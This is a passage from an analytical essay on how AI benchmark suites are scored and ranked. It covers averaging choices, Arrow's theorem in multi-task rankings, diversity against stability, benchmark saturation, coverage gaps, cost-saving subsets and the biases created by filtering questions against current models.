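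How the scores were averaged mattered less in this case. Zhai and colleagues tried seven alternatives to the plain mean, including the geometric mean and the average rank. Each alternative reversed the order of fewer than about ten of the 153 pairs among their 18 methods. But those methods ranged from very poor to very good, which makes their order easy to preserve. The choice of average can matter a great deal when scores have no upper limit. Dehghani and colleagues point out that the mean score on a set of 46 Atari games depends mostly on a few games, such as Atlantis, in which programs score far higher than people. Many researchers therefore report the median.

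Coding tests have the same problem. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) examines tests in which AI agents make software run faster. One of these tests, SWE-fficiency, uses a scoring rule under which a few tasks with little speed-up can account for most of an agent's score. The study recommends that leaderboards publish the weight of each task and compare agents under several scoring rules.

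### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, argue that this kind of instability is unavoidable. They treat a suite as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some suites, such as GLUE, average the scores across tasks. Others, such as HELM, use only the order of the models on each task and rank each model by how often it beats the others.

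For suites that use only the order, they apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about voting around 1950. With at least three models and three tasks, and no restriction on how the tasks may rank the models, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- no single task dictates the final order;
- a model that beats another on every task finishes ahead of it;
- the order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task, and not on which other models took part.

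In practice, the last condition is the one that fails. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, X, Y and Z, which a fourth model, W, then joins:

| Number of tasks | Order before W joins | Order after W joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z | X, Y, W, Z |
| 3 | Y, Z, X | Y, W, Z, X |
| 2 | Z, X, Y | Z, X, Y, W |

Before W joins, X and Y have ten wins each and Z has seven. Afterwards Y has 19 wins and X has 16 (the paper gives X 17, an error that does not affect the order). Y now leads X, although neither has changed and the original three keep the same order on every task. On more than half of the eleven suites of this type that Zhang and Hardt tested, adding suitably chosen models could move a leading model by at least half the length of the list of top models.

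For suites that average scores, they measured stability by adding noise to the answer key. Like other random label errors, this noise shrinks the gaps between models on a task without changing their order, so the task counts for less in the average. In the example of A and B, randomising more than 80% of the speech and text answers would put A first, because it would shrink B's 15-point leads to less than three points.

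Zhang and Hardt searched for the mixture of noise that would upset each ranking most. They compared the result with the suite's diversity, on a scale from 0, where all tasks rank the models identically, to about 1, where the rankings are unrelated:

| Suite | Diversity | Largest move by one model, as a share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 33% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 72% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 86% |

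Across all the averaged suites, the correlation between diversity and this largest move was 0.77. It was 0.96 with a measure that covers the whole ranking. Both figures include two artificial suites, one with identical tasks and one with random scores, whose extreme positions strengthen the correlation. The search also looked for the worst case and could randomise up to about 99% of a task's answers, which no real organiser would do.

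The basic trade-off is nevertheless hard to dispute. The overall ranking depends on how the tasks are weighted unless every task ranks the models in the same order. But this is a problem with using a single ranking more than with the variety of tasks. Noise in the speech test does not change which model is better at text, so a more diverse suite is no less informative to someone who reads the results task by task.

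### Reporting each domain separately

A buyer who looks only at the overall winner of a broad test suite can choose a model that is weak at the work they need. The newsletter SemiAnalysis launched GDPx in November 2026, with 206 tasks in eleven domains, from chip design to law. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering.

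However, a suite large enough to rank models overall may be too small to show which domains each model is good at. A suite with 206 tasks in eleven domains has about 19 tasks per domain. If each task is scored pass or fail, a model that passes half the tasks in a domain has a standard error of about 11 percentage points there.

Combining the results of a broad test suite into one score requires choosing weights. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, gives knowledge work, coding, science and general ability equal weight in its Intelligence Index. When it introduced version 5 of the index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra scored 57. Equal weights are a reasonable convention, but slightly different ones could reverse a one-point lead.

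### How long difficulty lasts

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult original mathematics problems, was extremely hard when it appeared. In November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of the problems. The writer Benjamin Todd, who scored a set of AI forecasts in October 2026, had predicted that models would reach 32% by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, appeared in January 2025, when the leading models scored below 10%. That November, Google reported a score of 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original as a legacy test, alongside GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro.

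The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark still separates leading models well, with a gap of about 20 points between the first and the other two.

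FrontierMath went from nearly impossible for models to nearly solved in under two years, and the top score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months. A very low first score does not guarantee that a benchmark will remain difficult for long. Being new does not guarantee it either, since Akhtar and colleagues found only a weak link between a benchmark's age and its saturation. Scores on GDPx, where the best model scored 12% at launch, could rise just as quickly.

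Some failures disappear even faster because they come from how people used the model. In 2022, Suzgun and colleagues collected 23 BIG-bench tasks on which language models had not matched the average human rater. In the same paper, they got one model to beat the average rater on 17 of the 23 by having it write out its reasoning first. Better training recipes similarly removed much of the collapse reported in Sparsity May Cry.

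Replacing tests on a schedule is the obvious answer to saturation, but it makes scores hard to compare over time. Artificial Analysis updated its index nine months after the previous major version, dropping three tests and removing saturated questions from another. In the new version, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download or soon will be able to) trails the leader by 12 points, up from 3. If both figures cover much the same models, most of that change comes from the choice of tests. The company has started a separate index that tracks progress on one continuous scale.

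### What no suite can cover

The broadest objection is that a finite set of tasks cannot measure general ability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, by Raji, Bender and colleagues, makes this objection and takes its title from a children's story in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum's rooms cover arbitrary categories, such as carrots and things that can tickle you, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

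Raji and colleagues argue that suites such as GLUE are convenience samples, built from whatever datasets were easily available. In their view, a real test of language understanding would use tasks derived from a theory of what understanding involves. Adding more tasks does not solve this problem if they are also chosen for convenience.

VTAB is open to this criticism. It formally defines its measure as the expected score on a task drawn at random from everything a person can do by sight, but its makers chose the 19 tasks by hand, so the average is not a statistical estimate of that quantity. HELM answers part of the objection by publishing a map with gaps, where readers can see what has not been tested. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, make a narrower claim. They openly selected the domains where they expect AI to earn the most money and deliberately left out government, real estate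 and insurance, so readers can see the choice and disagree with it.

Labels can also make coverage look clearer than it is. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) compares coding benchmarks by the kinds of change their tasks require. Three are described as testing the addition of new features. One forbids adding or deleting functions, while another is built by deleting working code, which the agent must restore. The study suggests that companies measure their own past code changes in the same way and look for kinds of work that the benchmarks miss.

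The objection is therefore valid against claims of general ability, but it does not justify testing on only one task. A suite with five kinds of task still provides better evidence about a method than a suite with one kind, as long as researchers limit their claims to what they tested.

### Overlap and cost

A more practical objection is that most of the extra tests are redundant. *Vygotsky Distance* (2024) finds many nearly identical tasks within benchmarks and proposes keeping a smaller set. In HELM, models with high accuracy also tended to do well on robustness and fairness. If scores are correlated in this way, adding another test will rarely change how models rank.

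High correlations can be misleading, though, because they usually come from comparing models of very different quality. Suppose scores on two tests have a correlation of $r$ across all models, and the leading models are spread over only a fraction $u$ of the full range on one test. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, the correlation among the leaders is

$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}.$$

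With $r = 0.9$ and $u = 1/3$, this is about 0.57. Two tests can therefore look interchangeable overall and still often rank the best models differently. Correlation also reflects only the order of the models. Accuracy and robustness were strongly correlated in HELM, even though one model lost 34 points on altered questions.

The money and computing that broad test suites require are a serious problem for small research groups. HELM required 4,939 runs, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours on graphics processors, which would keep one processor busy for more than two years. Testing trained models on images can take much less computing. Zhai and colleagues put a run of VTAB with 1,000 images per task at three hours on one processor for a standard network. Comparing training methods takes a lot of computing because each method needs its own trained networks, and *MMDG-Bench*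 required 7,402 of them.

Researchers who only need to rank agents can save money by running a subset of a benchmark's tasks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compared ways of choosing the subset by measuring how well its ranking correlated with the full benchmark's, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Random subsets did well on average, but their worst correlation was −0.19. Subsets of medium-difficulty tasks were much more reliable, with a worst correlation of 0.56 on a benchmark that had only a handful of such tasks and correlations above 0.87 where there were enough of them. This makes sense because a task that every agent passes or every agent fails doesn't help rank them.

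Such a subset is useful during development, when people compare many versions of a model. It is a poor replacement for the full suite before release, because it leaves out the easy tasks, where a failure would be most surprising. Zhai and colleagues also warn that a subset chosen for one group of models may not suit the next, and that developers can more easily overfit to a small set.

### Tests built to defeat current models

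Many hard test suites get their difficulty from the way their questions were filtered. Humanity's Last Exam includes only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, and Kelly and colleagues used a looser filter for Humanity's First Exam. Such filtering creates two distortions, even if every question is fair.

Suppose models P and Q each answer 80% of a pool of 1,000 questions correctly, their errors are unrelated, and each model gives the same answer whenever a question is repeated. If the organisers keep only the 200 questions that P got wrong, P will score zero and Q will score about 80%, although they are equally good. In reality, models share many errors, so the effect is smaller, but filtering still puts the models used for it at a disadvantage.

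Filtering also distorts the trend in scores. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each question right, and the organisers keep only the questions it failed. When it takes the new test, it will score about 50% without having improved. Luck of this kind could explain a rise of a few points in a filtered benchmark's first months, but not a rise from under 2% to 94%.

WILDS includes a dataset only if a standard model lost a lot of accuracy on data from a new source. Because all ten datasets were chosen for their large drops, they can't be used to estimate how often such drops occur. Koh and colleagues also published five examples of shifts that caused no such drop, including one with street scenes for self-driving cars and one with restaurant reviews.

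Other organisers could do the same. They could also publish the models' scores on a random sample of the unfiltered questions, which would show readers how common the failures are. Filtering with models outside the comparison would avoid directly disadvantaging any model being compared.
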